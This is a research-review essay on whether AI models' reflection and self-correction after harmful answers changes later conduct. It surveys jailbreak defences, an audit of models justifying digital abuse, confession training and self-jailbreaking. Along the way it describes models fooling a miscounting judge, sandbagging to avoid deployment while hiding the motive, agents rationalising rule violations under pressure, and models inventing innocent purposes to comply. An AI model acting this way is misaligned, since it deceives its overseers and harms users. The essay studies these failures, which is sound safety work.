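The method fails when the model doesn't recognise the harm. When attackers disguised their requests as language games, unlimited checks reduced attack success from 88.62% to 46.22% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and only from 95.77% to 84.79% for Qwen. An attack that hid requests in program code still succeeded against the same Llama model about 60% of the time. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also warn that a choice between two words is too coarse for subtle cases and could interrupt harmless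 answers.

Each check takes computing time, including on the harmless requests that make up most ordinary use. To reduce this time, the researchers trained a small separate network to predict how many checks a request needs. With this network, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took about 4,000 seconds to complete a set of harmless summarising tasks, and an attack that supplies the opening of a harmful answer succeeded 8% of the time. With one fixed check per answer, the model took 4,822 seconds and the attack succeeded 10% of the time.

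A developer could instead have a separate guardrail model inspect the answers, but a guardrail the size of the main model roughly doubles the memory required. In a comparison of six guardrails with self-checking on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the strongest guardrail did better than self-checking on three of six sets of harmful requests, worse on two and equally well on one. Self-checking can therefore compete with a dedicated guardrail, at least on these tests.

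### Repeated critique and revision

In *Break the Breakout*, Kim and Cho (2025) had two 7-billion-parameter models with little safety training criticise and rewrite their harmful answers to 619 adversarial prompts over several rounds. One round cut the attack success rate from 74.1% to 2.0% for Starling and from 79.7% to 5.3% for Zephyr. With only a standing reminder to behave responsibly, the rates were 48.8% and 64.4%.

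The gains began to level off after the fourth round, and the rate never reached zero. Most of the remaining failures happened during rewriting. The model would correctly describe the problem but then produce another harmful answer, because it was still following the attacker's instructions, which remained in the prompt. Presenting the old request and answer as data rather than as instructions lowered the rate after one round to 0.5% and 1.8%.

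These results are better evidence that models can repair harmful answers than that they can detect them. A separate scoring model decided which answers needed revision, and the critique prompt then told the model that its answer contained harmful content. Kim and Cho did this because the models might otherwise overlook the harm. They used the same scoring model to measure success, so any harm it missed would be neither revised nor counted.

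Asking models to find the harm themselves has worked less well on newer systems. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1 on harmful requests embedded in short comic strips. They asked each model whether its previous answer was harmful and, if it said yes, had it write a safe version. This reduced harmful answers only modestly for most models.

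In a related setting, an outsider plants an instruction or preference in material that a model reads. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tested asking the model to check, before responding, that its answer hadn't adopted any planted material. GPT-4o-mini adopted it in 75% of runs with or without the request. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 70% to 80% with the request, but each condition had 20 runs, so the difference is only two runs and could easily be chance. The paper argues that a model can't reliably check itself when the planted material also influences the check, and a separate detector did reduce GPT-4o-mini's rate to 23%.

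### Training a model to recover partway through

Developers can also train a model to correct itself without being prompted. This is especially relevant to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, report that these models often correct their mistakes in other subjects but struggle to recover once an attack has led their reasoning towards harm. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes models that identify a risk and then override their own assessment, so noticing a risk doesn't always prevent a harmful answer.

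Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, added a special token that a model can produce mid-answer to start checking what it has written. Training with this token reduced harmful compliance from 13.8% to 4.1%. The training also made the models safer against an attack designed to defeat it.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REFLECTOR*, used a similar idea against requests that conceal their purpose in a puzzle or a multi-step task. In outline, one of their training examples contains:

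1. a disguised harmful request;
2. the beginning of a compliant answer, which the model wrote itself and the researchers cut off at a random point;
3. a marker that opens a reflection, followed by a statement that the plan is dangerous and wrong;
4. a second marker, followed by a safer direction to take;
5. a safe ending, which the model writes after reading the reflection.

GPT-5, a stronger model than the one being trained, wrote the reflections. The model being trained was fine-tuned on 1,500 such examples and 500 ordinary ones, then went through reinforcement learning. It earned a reward for a safe final answer, with a bonus if it had also reflected. If it reflected and still gave a harmful answer, it received a penalty equal to the bonus.

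The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resisted 10% to 43% of attacks, depending on which of four disguises the attacks used. Prompting it to criticise itself while answering raised this range only to 15–49%, while training raised it to 92–97%. A prompted model can still answer without stopping, which may explain why prompting worked much less well than the forced interruptions of Progressive Self-Reflection.

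The trained model may be safer for reasons other than its visible reflection. When Ma and colleagues blocked it from producing the reflection marker, its success rate against one disguise fell only from 92.3% to 90.8%. They conclude that the model has internalised the correction, but training may simply have made it more likely to refuse. The length of its answers fits either explanation. On one set of harmful requests, answers averaged 296 tokens originally, 392 after fine-tuning and 303 after reinforcement learning. By that last stage, the model needed little more computation than the original, and it may also have been doing much less reflection than after fine-tuning.

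In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a model teach itself to recover. They take part of the model's own flawed reasoning about a harmful request, place it at the start of a new response, and have the model continue with a set of safety rules in its prompt. If the model still doesn't refuse, they add a hint that the request is harmful and the reasoning may be flawed. They keep the successful attempts, fine-tune the original model on them, and use the improved model to generate data for another round. The fine-tuning raises this quantity:

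log P(corrected reasoning, safe answer | request, flawed beginning; weights)

Unlike the training examples in Constitutional AI, these examples include a flawed beginning in the context. The researchers train the model to continue from that beginning, but not to produce it.

The full procedure raised the average safety score on six kinds of attack from 21.9% to 93.6% for one 14-billion-parameter model and from 20.8% to 94.2% for another. Just putting the rules in the prompt gave about 84% for both, and fine-tuning on reasoning that followed the rules gave 81.1% and 87.4% on its own. So most of the improvement came from the rules. Practice in recovering from a bad start and the repeated rounds can account for only the last 7 to 12 points.

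*Self-ReSET* isolates the effect of such practice more clearly. During reinforcement learning, a guard model checks the reasoning and saves it up to the point where it becomes unsafe. Later training resumes from these saved failures. On one set of adversarial requests, a 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 48.1% of the time before training, 70.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 91.3% when training included its own failures. Recovery was still difficult when the reasoning drifted towards harm gradually. On a test of such cases, the trained model succeeded 23.5% of the time, up from zero before training.

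### The effect on harmless requests

A safety check that stops harmful answers can also stop useful ones. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about closing a program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse it. Having the model read its answer should help, since instructions for closing a program look less alarming than the question. This would fit the translation experiment, where GPT-4o-mini kept more harmless sentences when it reviewed its answers than when it was warned in advance.

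Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, found that having a model reason about a request before answering can also help. When they prompted a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to do this, it answered 94% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 84%, but it also complied with 1% of harmful requests, up from none. They then fine-tuned 15 pretrained models, adding written reasoning to the 200 refusals in a set of 2,000 examples. With reasoning written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B answered 96% of the harmless questions, compared with 64% when the refusals contained no reasoning.

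Wrongful refusals fell less when the pretrained models wrote their own reasoning. Gemma-2-9B's harmful compliance also rose slightly when it did so, from 4% to 7% on one test and from 7% to 10% on another.

Reflection can make a model more cautious if the instructions mention only danger. Wu and colleagues found that prompts with only safety rules greatly increased wrongful refusals, so they added general rules about being helpful. Without those rules, their two trained models wrongly refused more often (15.9% compared with 11.6%, and 18.7% compared with 14.1%), with almost no gain in safety. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe how a small slip in reasoning can grow into harmful compliance or excessive refusal. They blame training that shows models only perfect reasoning and never how to correct a mistake.

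Training a model to recover doesn't have to make it refuse more often. *Self-ReSET* rewards a model for answering harmless requests as well as for handling harmful ones safely. After training, two of its three models answered more harmless questions that sound dangerous, with one rising from 91.2% to 96.4%. The third model fell from 98.8% to 96.4%.

In the comic-strip experiments, asking a model to judge and rewrite its answer usually had little effect on wrongful refusals and sometimes reduced them. Two other defences prevented more harm, but they increased wrongful refusals by over 80% on several models. Tan and colleagues also compared automatic judges with human ones and found the automatic judges notably less reliable on sensitive but harmless answers, so small differences in these scores deserve some caution.

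### The request after the revised answer

Nearly all of these experiments end when the model finishes the answer it is checking, so they measure whether the wifi answer improves but not how the model handles the flatmate request that follows. Two tests used longer interactions. Against an attack that spreads a harmful goal over several messages, REFLECTOR raised the rate of successful defence from 21% to 91%. STAR-S raised a model's safety score from 41.6% to 71.0% on tasks involving software tools, although the training used only single exchanges. Both results suggest that the training carries over to longer interactions, but neither test has a model produce a harmful answer, correct it, and then face a new request.

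How revision affects the reply to the flatmate request probably depends on what the method leaves in the context. Progressive Self-Reflection deletes the harmful text and the verdict, so the model seems to have answered safely from the start. If harmful answers make further harm more likely, removing them could make later replies safer even though the model has learned nothing from the correction. In REFLECTOR's format, the harmful opening and the reflection both stay in the answer unless the developer removes them. A direct test would use the same revised wifi answer, word for word, in every conversation, include the draft and critique in only half of them, and then send the flatmate request in all of them.

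## The view that admitting harm does not change later conduct

When a model revises a harmful answer, the revision usually includes or implies an admission that the first answer was harmful. Some researchers warn that this admission is just more text, and that a model that produces a convincing one may still do the same harm on the next request.

The weaker version of this view is that an admission of harm is weak evidence of how a model will behave later, and several recent experiments support it. The stronger version is that admitting harm has no effect on later behaviour. That would fit with research suggesting that moral self-correction is superficial, but hardly anyone has designed an experiment that could test this causal claim.

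### The Barcelona audit

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, a University of Barcelona study, is the closest thing to a direct test. In December 2025, the researchers asked six commercial systems for short first-person messages justifying digital abuse of a woman, such as tracking her phone or sharing intimate images of her.

The requests combined five relationships (from wife to stranger), four kinds of abuse, four histories of consent and four degrees of resistance, from silence to consulting a lawyer. This gave 320 scenarios, each worded five ways, for a total of 1,600 requests. Every system received each request once, in a new session.

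Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash refused fewer than 1% of the requests. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and gave 142 harmful answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6% and gave 54. The researchers counted an answer as harmful even if it carried a warning, as 43 of Claude's 54 did. These answers typically began by calling the behaviour wrong or possibly illegal, then redescribed it as care or openness between partners, and ended with the justification the user had asked for.

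The researchers answered each of the 6,573 harmful outputs with the same message. They told the model that its text justified violating someone's consent and could enable harm, and instructed it not to write such justifications. They asked it to recognise the harm and encourage accountability instead, and added that the behaviour might be illegal under a European Union directive on violence against women. All six models acknowledged the harm and agreed with the criticism every time.

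The researchers then sent the original requests again in fresh sessions, without the criticism.

| System | Harmful answers at first | Harmful again the same day | Harmful again a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 1,600 | 52 of 54 | 54 of 54 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 142 of 1,600 | 137 of 142 | 140 of 142 |
| The four permissive systems | 6,377 of 6,400 | at least 99% | at least 99% |

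By contrast, when a warning preceded the request, the six systems refused 1,918 of 1,920 requests, including nearly all of those sent to the four systems that otherwise refused almost nothing. The researchers placed this warning, which was 60 to 80 words long, before one request from each scenario. In it they cited the same directive, stated that they would treat text supporting digital abuse as harmful, and told the model to weigh the request in that light before responding.

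### Why the same requests failed again

The result in fresh sessions was inevitable because the models' weights had not changed and the criticism was no longer in the context. The researchers say so themselves, and treat the retest as a measure of what ordinary users encounter when they repeat the same request. Claude and ChatGPT refused a few requests the second time, probably because models choose words partly at random.

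The retest does show that the failures are stable. If Claude's 3.4% failure rate had been random across all the requests, only about 2 of the 54 would have failed again. Particular requests fail almost every time, especially those about a wife or partner. In 300 pairs of requests that differed only in how they described the woman, Claude gave 10.8 times as many harmful answers for labels like "my wife" as for labels like "a stranger", and ChatGPT gave 4.4 times as many. Developers have a specific fault to fix, regardless of what the model admits about it.

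Some of the retest figures are less reliable than the counts for Claude and ChatGPT. The researchers estimate overall failure rates, such as 3.25% for Claude on the same day, but they retested only the requests that had failed. The estimates assume that both systems would again refuse everything they had refused before, so the true rates could be higher. For the four permissive systems, the researchers report only "at least 99%", without counts.

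Within the original conversation, the audit measured only whether the model agreed with the critic, not how it replied to a repeated or new harmful request. That agreement isn't surprising, because the researchers had instructed the model to recognise the harm. They also didn't include a comparison group of harmful answers that received no comment. Such a group would matter in a longer conversation, because models sometimes return to safe answers unprompted.

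The legal warning was in the models' context when they answered the requests with the preamble, but no warning was in their context when they answered the retests. The contrast between the two therefore does not show that prevention works and correction doesn't. A fair comparison would keep the criticism in context and repeat the request in the same conversation.

There is some reason to expect the models to refuse in that test, because the criticism mentions the same directive as the preamble. But a refusal could be due to the legal warning, the instruction to stop or the model's own admission, and separating these causes would take more test conditions. It would also be useful to test the preamble on harmless requests, to check that it doesn't make the models refuse ordinary messages between partners.

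### Agents that admit an error and leave it in place

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) studied what agents do about damage they have caused and could repair. The damage comes from ordinary mistakes rather than from complying with harmful requests. In one case, an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line and gets a message that the change succeeded.

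The researchers collected 129 mistakes that agents had made in earlier task attempts. They restored the software to its state just after each mistake and had 12 models carry on from there, usually inheriting a history that another model had written. Each model faced each mistake under four conditions (only the ten open-weight models did the tasks involving personal apps):

- no help;
- a one-sentence notice that an earlier action in the conversation was a mistake;
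- the notice and the location of the mistaken action;
- a repair plan, which also described what the action had changed, how to undo it where this was possible, and when to involve the user.

Telling the models they had a mistake to fix made almost no difference. In 455 runs per condition on telecom and banking tasks, they corrected the error 9 times with no help, 11 times when told there was a mistake, 14 times when told where it was, and 54 times when given a plan. On a second set of tasks, with 444 runs per condition, the counts in the same order were 11, 11, 11 and 72.

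These totals are low partly because some of the errors can't be undone. Dokme and colleagues had carried out a working fix for 57 of the 129 errors before testing any model, and proved that 15 others had no fix. On the telecom errors with a known fix, the notice raised the correction rate by 0.9 percentage points, the location by 2.3 and the plan by 20.9. Only the plan's effect is clearly distinguishable from zero.

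The models admitted errors much more often than they repaired them. The table covers the 18 telecom errors with a known fix, when the models had a repair plan.

| Model | Told the user about the error | Corrected the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 56% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 67% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61% | 0% |
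| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6% | 17% |

Four of these models told the user about the errors equally often, but the share they corrected ranged from 17% to 56%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B corrected as many errors as Qwen3-4B but almost never mentioned them. The plan encouraged the models to explain the error to the user, so some of them may have followed the easier part of their instructions. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user in 74% of runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%, even after being informed of the mistake.

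The study also contains some evidence about conduct after the mistake. In 26% of its runs on these errors, gpt-oss-20b never fixed the error and made another change to the same item, such as switching on roaming for the same line again. Dokme and colleagues did not judge whether each of these changes was itself a mistake. On the second set of tasks, models with a plan corrected the error in 84 runs but later reversed the correction in 13 of them. In a separate test, the researchers' software made the repair before the model continued, and the model reversed it at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

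GPT-6.1-sol is an exception. On the telecom and banking tasks, it made all the corrections that happened without a plan, and its count rose from 9 out of 38 to 11 with the notice and 14 with the location. With the location, it made 11 full recoveries, which required finishing the task properly as well as fixing the error. In nine of these, it fixed the error and then told the user. Weaker models may therefore fail to repair errors they admit because they can repeat that something went wrong but lack the skill to work out what to do about it. The evidence is thin because each combination of model, error and condition was run only once, and an AI judge decided whether the model had told the user.

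### Apologies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

An apology often implies a promise to behave differently. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether models keep that promise. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version of the experiment, they get 2 penalty points each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets none and the other gets 10. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect.

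The researchers used two copies of the same model as the players and told them how the previous round had gone, although the models hadn't played it. In most trials, they also learned the result of an even earlier round and who had apologised after it. Each player then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and gave a reason. After seeing each other's decisions and messages, both made one more choice.

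| Model and previous round | Cooperated after apologising | Cooperated without apologising |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, both had defected | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, only it had defected | 73% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, only the other player had defected | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral Large 3, both had defected | 49% | 94% |

Claude's apologies for its own defection were a fairly good sign that it would cooperate later, but Mistral's apologies after mutual defection were a bad sign. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised after defecting, and then nearly always cooperated. There are too few cases where these two models didn't apologise to tell whether their apologies predicted cooperation.

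The reasons the models gave were no more reliable. When Claude alone had defected and cited repairing trust as its reason, both players cooperated next in about 74% of trials. When Mistral cited the same reason in the same situation, both cooperated in about 23% and both defected in about 49%.

None of these comparisons shows that apologising changed what a model did. The models chose whether to apologise, and whatever led them to apologise could also have led them to cooperate. One possible cause is how the players had behaved earlier. After mutual defection, Claude apologised in about 98% of trials if both players had apologised in the earlier round, but in only 42% if Claude alone had apologised.

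The resulting illusion can be large. Suppose a model plays 100 rounds after a friendly history and 100 after a hostile one, and apologising has no effect on its next choice.

| History (all figures invented) | Apologised | Of these, cooperated | Didn't apologise | Of these, cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| Hostile | 30 | 12 | 70 | 28 |
| Both together | 120 | 93 (78%) | 80 | 37 (46%) |

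With or without an apology, the model cooperates 90% of the time after the friendly history and 40% of the time after the hostile one. Yet when the two histories are combined, the gap between trials with and without an apology is 32 points, slightly more than Claude's 28-point gap after mutual defection. Ufeoshi and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations. To find a causal effect, they would have to assign apologies at random, for instance by inserting an apology into half the trials and a neutral message of the same length into the other half.

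In a second experiment, the models could add compensation to an apology by taking on some of the other player's penalty points. People tend to find an apology more sincere when the person apologising gives something up. After defecting alone, GPT-5.5 offered compensation in 29 of 30 trials, and both players then cooperated every time. Claude offered it in 14 of 30, and both players cooperated in 3 of those 14, compared with 9 of the 16 trials in which it only apologised. After both players defected, Mistral offered compensation in all 30 trials and then cooperated in 9.

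Some of the mismatches may be due to confusion. Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that both players choose the defecting option and described this as cooperation. If a model has mixed up the options, its message and its next choice can both be wrong but consistent with each other. When the other player had defected and Mistral had not, Mistral apologised in all 30 trials of the second experiment, recommended the defecting option as a way to cooperate, and then chose it every time. A short game with abstract options also differs greatly from a request for help with spying. It can show that a model's conduct does not always match its apology, but not how often this happens after harmful compliance.

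### Training a model to confess

Developers can also directly train models to admit what they did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which the developer asks a version of GPT-5 Thinking for a confession after it has answered. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.

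During training, the model receives one reward for its answer, based on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and a separate reward for its confession, based on honesty alone. The confession's score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it can therefore keep the reward for cheating and receive another for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

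They argue that this should produce honest reports even if the judge is imperfect. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then earns more reward on average. If a lie in the confession would also fool the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the model can point to the exact place where it cheated.

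In one test, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" or "(18)" without matching those lengths, which fooled a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported failing to meet the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. The unreported share would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it misbehaved in 60%.

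OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. Its announcement mentions a comparison with a model trained the same way without confessions, but does not report how often either model misbehaved in its main answers. There is little reason to expect an improvement from the reward scheme, because misbehaving and then confessing does not lower the model's main score. Training on confessions could still affect the main answers, for better or worse, because the same weights produce both.

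The experiment with the judge that couldn't count comes closest to showing what happens to conduct. As training went on, the model fooled the judge more often in its main answers, and its true accuracy, as measured by a stronger evaluator, fell. Meanwhile its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure. Its conduct worsened because it could exploit the reward, and OpenAI doesn't attribute the decline to the confessions.

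### What an honest admission is good for

Supporters of confession training can accept all this and still think the training is worthwhile, because an admission gives people information they can act on. A developer could withhold an answer that the model has reported as a violation, send it to a human reviewer, or look for the faulty reward that encouraged cheating. The model's conduct might then improve because somebody used its report, even if producing the report changed nothing. In the Barcelona audit, the admissions were lost when the session ended. A company that recorded them could have found the requests about wives and partners and trained on those.

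An admission is useful in this way only if the model makes it when it has done wrong and not otherwise. The audit couldn't test this, because its researchers criticised only harmful answers. A model that apologises whenever someone accuses it would also have scored 100%, and a developer would learn nothing from its apologies. Confession training addresses this better, since the developer asks for a report after good answers as well as bad ones. Barak and colleagues found that when the model had behaved well, it usually either said so or didn't mention the misbehaviour in question, even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed, when before it might have said it was unsure.

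Results were worse on a test of sandbagging, where models have a motive to do badly on purpose because a high score would prevent their deployment. After training, the model was less likely to confess fully. In most of its incomplete confessions, it admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid the deployment rule. This is a serious gap for oversight, because a developer would respond very differently to deliberate failure than to a lack of ability.

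Barak and colleagues also compared how useful confessions and the model's written reasoning were to a monitor, a second model that looks for problems. Confessions were less useful than the reasoning in many tests, though they helped in some. Many of these tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which isn't quite what a confession reports. Confessions also work when a model writes out no reasoning. But their format is rigid, so a model may answer honestly about the instructions it lists and leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

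Developers also can't penalise answers based on confessions without making confessions less useful for oversight. The model has an incentive to confess honestly because its confession can't lower the reward for its answer, and such penalties would give it an incentive to conceal misbehaviour. Developers can still repair a faulty test or block a bad answer after deployment, since neither step takes away reward for the answer that the model confessed to.

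## The view that reflection can make harmful compliance more likely

Some researchers argue that reflection can make harmful compliance more likely, not just fail to prevent it, because whatever a model writes about a request or an answer becomes part of the context for its next words. This could happen in two ways.

- Reflection can supply reasons to comply. Asked to think again about the wifi answer, a model might write that the user has probably just forgotten their own password. That excuse is still in the context when the flatmate request arrives.
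- Reflection can unsettle a sound refusal. A model that has declined to help read the flatmate's texts might give way when someone asks it to review its decision.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests how a model responds to another harmful request after reflecting on its own harmful answer, so all the evidence for this view is indirect.

### Agents that criticise their own plans

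Jiang and Tang (2026) come closest to testing this view directly in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*. They gave agents tasks in which following the rules meant failing the user. In one task, an agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning but may not book a flight. It finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late, then writes that the urgency justifies a flight as an exception. When the trip was not urgent, the agent also found no suitable train, but it refused.

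In one version of the experiment, the agents criticised their plans for possible violations before carrying them out. With self-criticism, GPT-4o followed 52.9% of the applicable rules instead of 54.5%, while Qwen3-32B followed 33.4% instead of 32.8%. Jiang and Tang conclude that self-criticism made GPT-4o's conduct under pressure worse, but differences this small, in opposite directions and reported without margins of error, could easily be noise.

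The agents did write slightly more elaborate excuses. On a scale from 0 to 5, the rationalisation score rose from 4.6 to 4.8 for GPT-4o and from 3.2 to 3.8 for Qwen. GPT-4o was also the judge, which Jiang and Tang acknowledge could bias the scores. The evidence is indirect because the agents criticised plans they had not yet carried out and so had no harmful action to reflect on.

### Self-jailbreaking

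A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes models that get past it through their own reasoning, without any trick from the user. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model notes that this is a crime. It then assumes that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the user never said so, and provides the plan. Other models assume that the request is fictional or hypothetical, think of good consequences, or speculate about legal exceptions.

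All these models had gone through harmless training in mathematics, science or programming. They ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters and included the s1.1 family, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Nvidia's Nemotron and smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Yong and Bach gave them 313 plainly harmful requests and limited their reasoning to 500 tokens.

The attack success rate for these systems was below 5% before the reasoning training and between 60% and 95% after it. The researchers used a low threshold for harm, 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. As few as 1,000 training examples were enough to produce self-jailbreaking in s1.1, and the researchers found no phrases typical of self-jailbreaking in those examples.

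After its labels agreed well with human labels on 250 cases, GPT-5 searched the reasoning for self-jailbreaking sentences. Such sentences preceded 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning.

To find out what the sentences do inside a model, Yong and Bach used its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. With pairs of opposing instructions, they made a model comply or refuse, and used the contrast in its activations to find a direction associated with compliance. They found a direction for perceived harm in the same way, by making the model classify requests as safe or unsafe. The score at layer *l* is then

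score = ⟨h_l, v_l⟩ / ‖V‖

where h_l is the activation at the end of a sentence, v_l is the direction at that layer, and V joins the directions from all layers. Subtracting the score before a sentence from the score after it, and averaging over the layers, gives the sentence's effect.

One example tracks s1.1-7B's response, sentence by sentence, to a request for a website promoting white supremacy. Early sentences raise the legal and ethical problems, but from the ninth on they suggest that the user may be curious, writing a story or studying extremism. Compliance rises and perceived harm falls, both substantially by the twentieth sentence, and the model goes on to outline the site. The example covers a single request to a single model, and the harm scores are confusingly described as both decreasing and becoming "less negative".

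The averages over 102 cases that the researchers annotated by hand are much better evidence. In each case, they kept the earlier reasoning fixed and had the model regenerate a self-jailbreaking sentence until GPT-5 no longer classified it as self-jailbreaking.

| Sentence | Change in compliance score | Change in perceived-harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Rewritten | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

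The researchers also artificially raised perceived harm just after a self-jailbreaking sentence. The more they raised it, the more often the model refused. So the excuse lowers perceived harm, and perceived harm affects the answer. However, the table compares only internal scores, so we can't tell from it how many harmful answers would have been refusals without the excuse.

The excuses can't explain all the harmful answers. At the end of the user's request, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B already had a high compliance score, while the model it came from had a very low one. At least 40% of each model's harmful answers followed reasoning that contained no self-jailbreaking. Harmless training had apparently made the models more compliant in general, and the excuses added to this.

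Yong and Bach restored most of the model's lost safety by adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety policies to the 1,000 science examples and retraining s1.1-7B from the same starting point. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. Self-jailbreaking still appeared in about 37% of its safe responses, so a model can write an excuse for complying and still refuse.

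This is limited evidence about reflection after harm, because the reasoning takes place before the model has answered and examines the user's request rather than the model's conduct. A model that can invent an innocent purpose for a request it is about to answer could presumably invent one for a request it has already answered, but that is an extrapolation.

### With and without written reasoning

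*When Models Outthink Their Safety* attributes more of the harm to this kind of reasoning, mainly because it uses a broader definition. On 2,000 requests, such reasoning accounts for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers in the main analysis and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. In the most common form, which makes up 57–59% of cases across five models, the model decides that a warning makes the answer acceptable. Most of Claude's harmful answers in the Barcelona audit also came with a warning.

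Inventing a harmless purpose makes up another 37–41%. For DeepSeek-R1, this works out to about 38% of all unsafe answers, which is within the range Yong and Bach report.

Counting excuses, like counting the apologies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, can't show that they caused what followed. Switching the reasoning off is more informative. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Thinking Backfires* with four Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 rated the models' answers to harmful requests as harmful.

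| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |

Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the cause must lie in the context. Yan and colleagues report that long reasoning often turned to how to carry out the request, such as how to write a detailed tutorial, and no longer addressed whether to carry it out.

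Part of the difference may instead arise because an empty reasoning block works as a cue to refuse. When Qwen3-4B answers without reasoning, its context contains an empty block where the reasoning would go. The researchers found components that draw on this block when the model refuses, and disabling them weakened refusal. If the empty block is a cue, filling it with any text at all might weaken refusal somewhat. This evidence, too, concerns reasoning before a first answer.

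### Nudges on moral questions

Models usually reflect on a harmful answer because somebody has objected to it, and the objection puts pressure on them to change it. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) studied how nine models respond to such pressure, using 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions with two possible answers each. They added a nudge, which was a claim, without reasons, that experts or most people favoured one answer. They varied the source, strength and direction of the nudge, as well as the instructions to the model, and collected 972,000 responses.

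A helpful nudge favours the correct answer and a misleading one favours the wrong answer. The researchers measure a model's selectivity with the ratio

A = (share of wrong answers corrected after a helpful nudge) / (share of right answers abandoned after a misleading nudge)

A ratio of 2 means a model is twice as likely to follow a nudge that improves its answer as one that worsens it, and a ratio of 1 means it follows both equally often. Under strong nudges, the average ratio was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones.

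The factual figure is an average of nine ratios, which range from 0.75 for Qwen3-14B to 3.26 for GPT-4o. Dividing the average rates instead (40.2% by 31.8%) gives only 1.26. On moral questions, the average rates were almost identical, at 36.8% for helpful nudges and 37.1% for misleading ones.

Kim and Flanigan then asked the models to reason step by step before answering. On moral questions, the models now followed 51.0% of the helpful nudges and 50.7% of the misleading ones, so reasoning made them easier to sway in both directions. The researchers examined 500 cases in which a model had reasoned and then given in to a misleading nudge. In 82% of the cases involving moral questions, the nudge had entered the reasoning itself. In another 16%, the reasoning reached the right conclusion but the model still gave the wrong answer.

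The average increase depends heavily on the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, which followed 11.5% of misleading moral nudges without reasoning and 90.7% with it. Leaving it out reduces the average increase from nearly 14 percentage points to about 5. In the published table, reasoning raised the rate in six of the nine models and lowered it in three, though the number of increases given in the text is seven. Larger models can also be affected, as GPT-4o's rate rose from 13.1% to 34.1% with reasoning.

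The ratio of 1.04 is also hard to interpret, because the models answered only 50.3% of the moral questions correctly before any nudge, which is no better than guessing. Both kinds of nudge in the ratio push a model towards the option it didn't choose, and they differ only in whether its first choice matched the official answer. If that match is due to chance, a model will follow both kinds equally often, however carefully it weighs outside opinions. Kim and Flanigan show that models also abandoned moral answers they had given with high confidence, but a model can be confident in an answer that differs from the official one.

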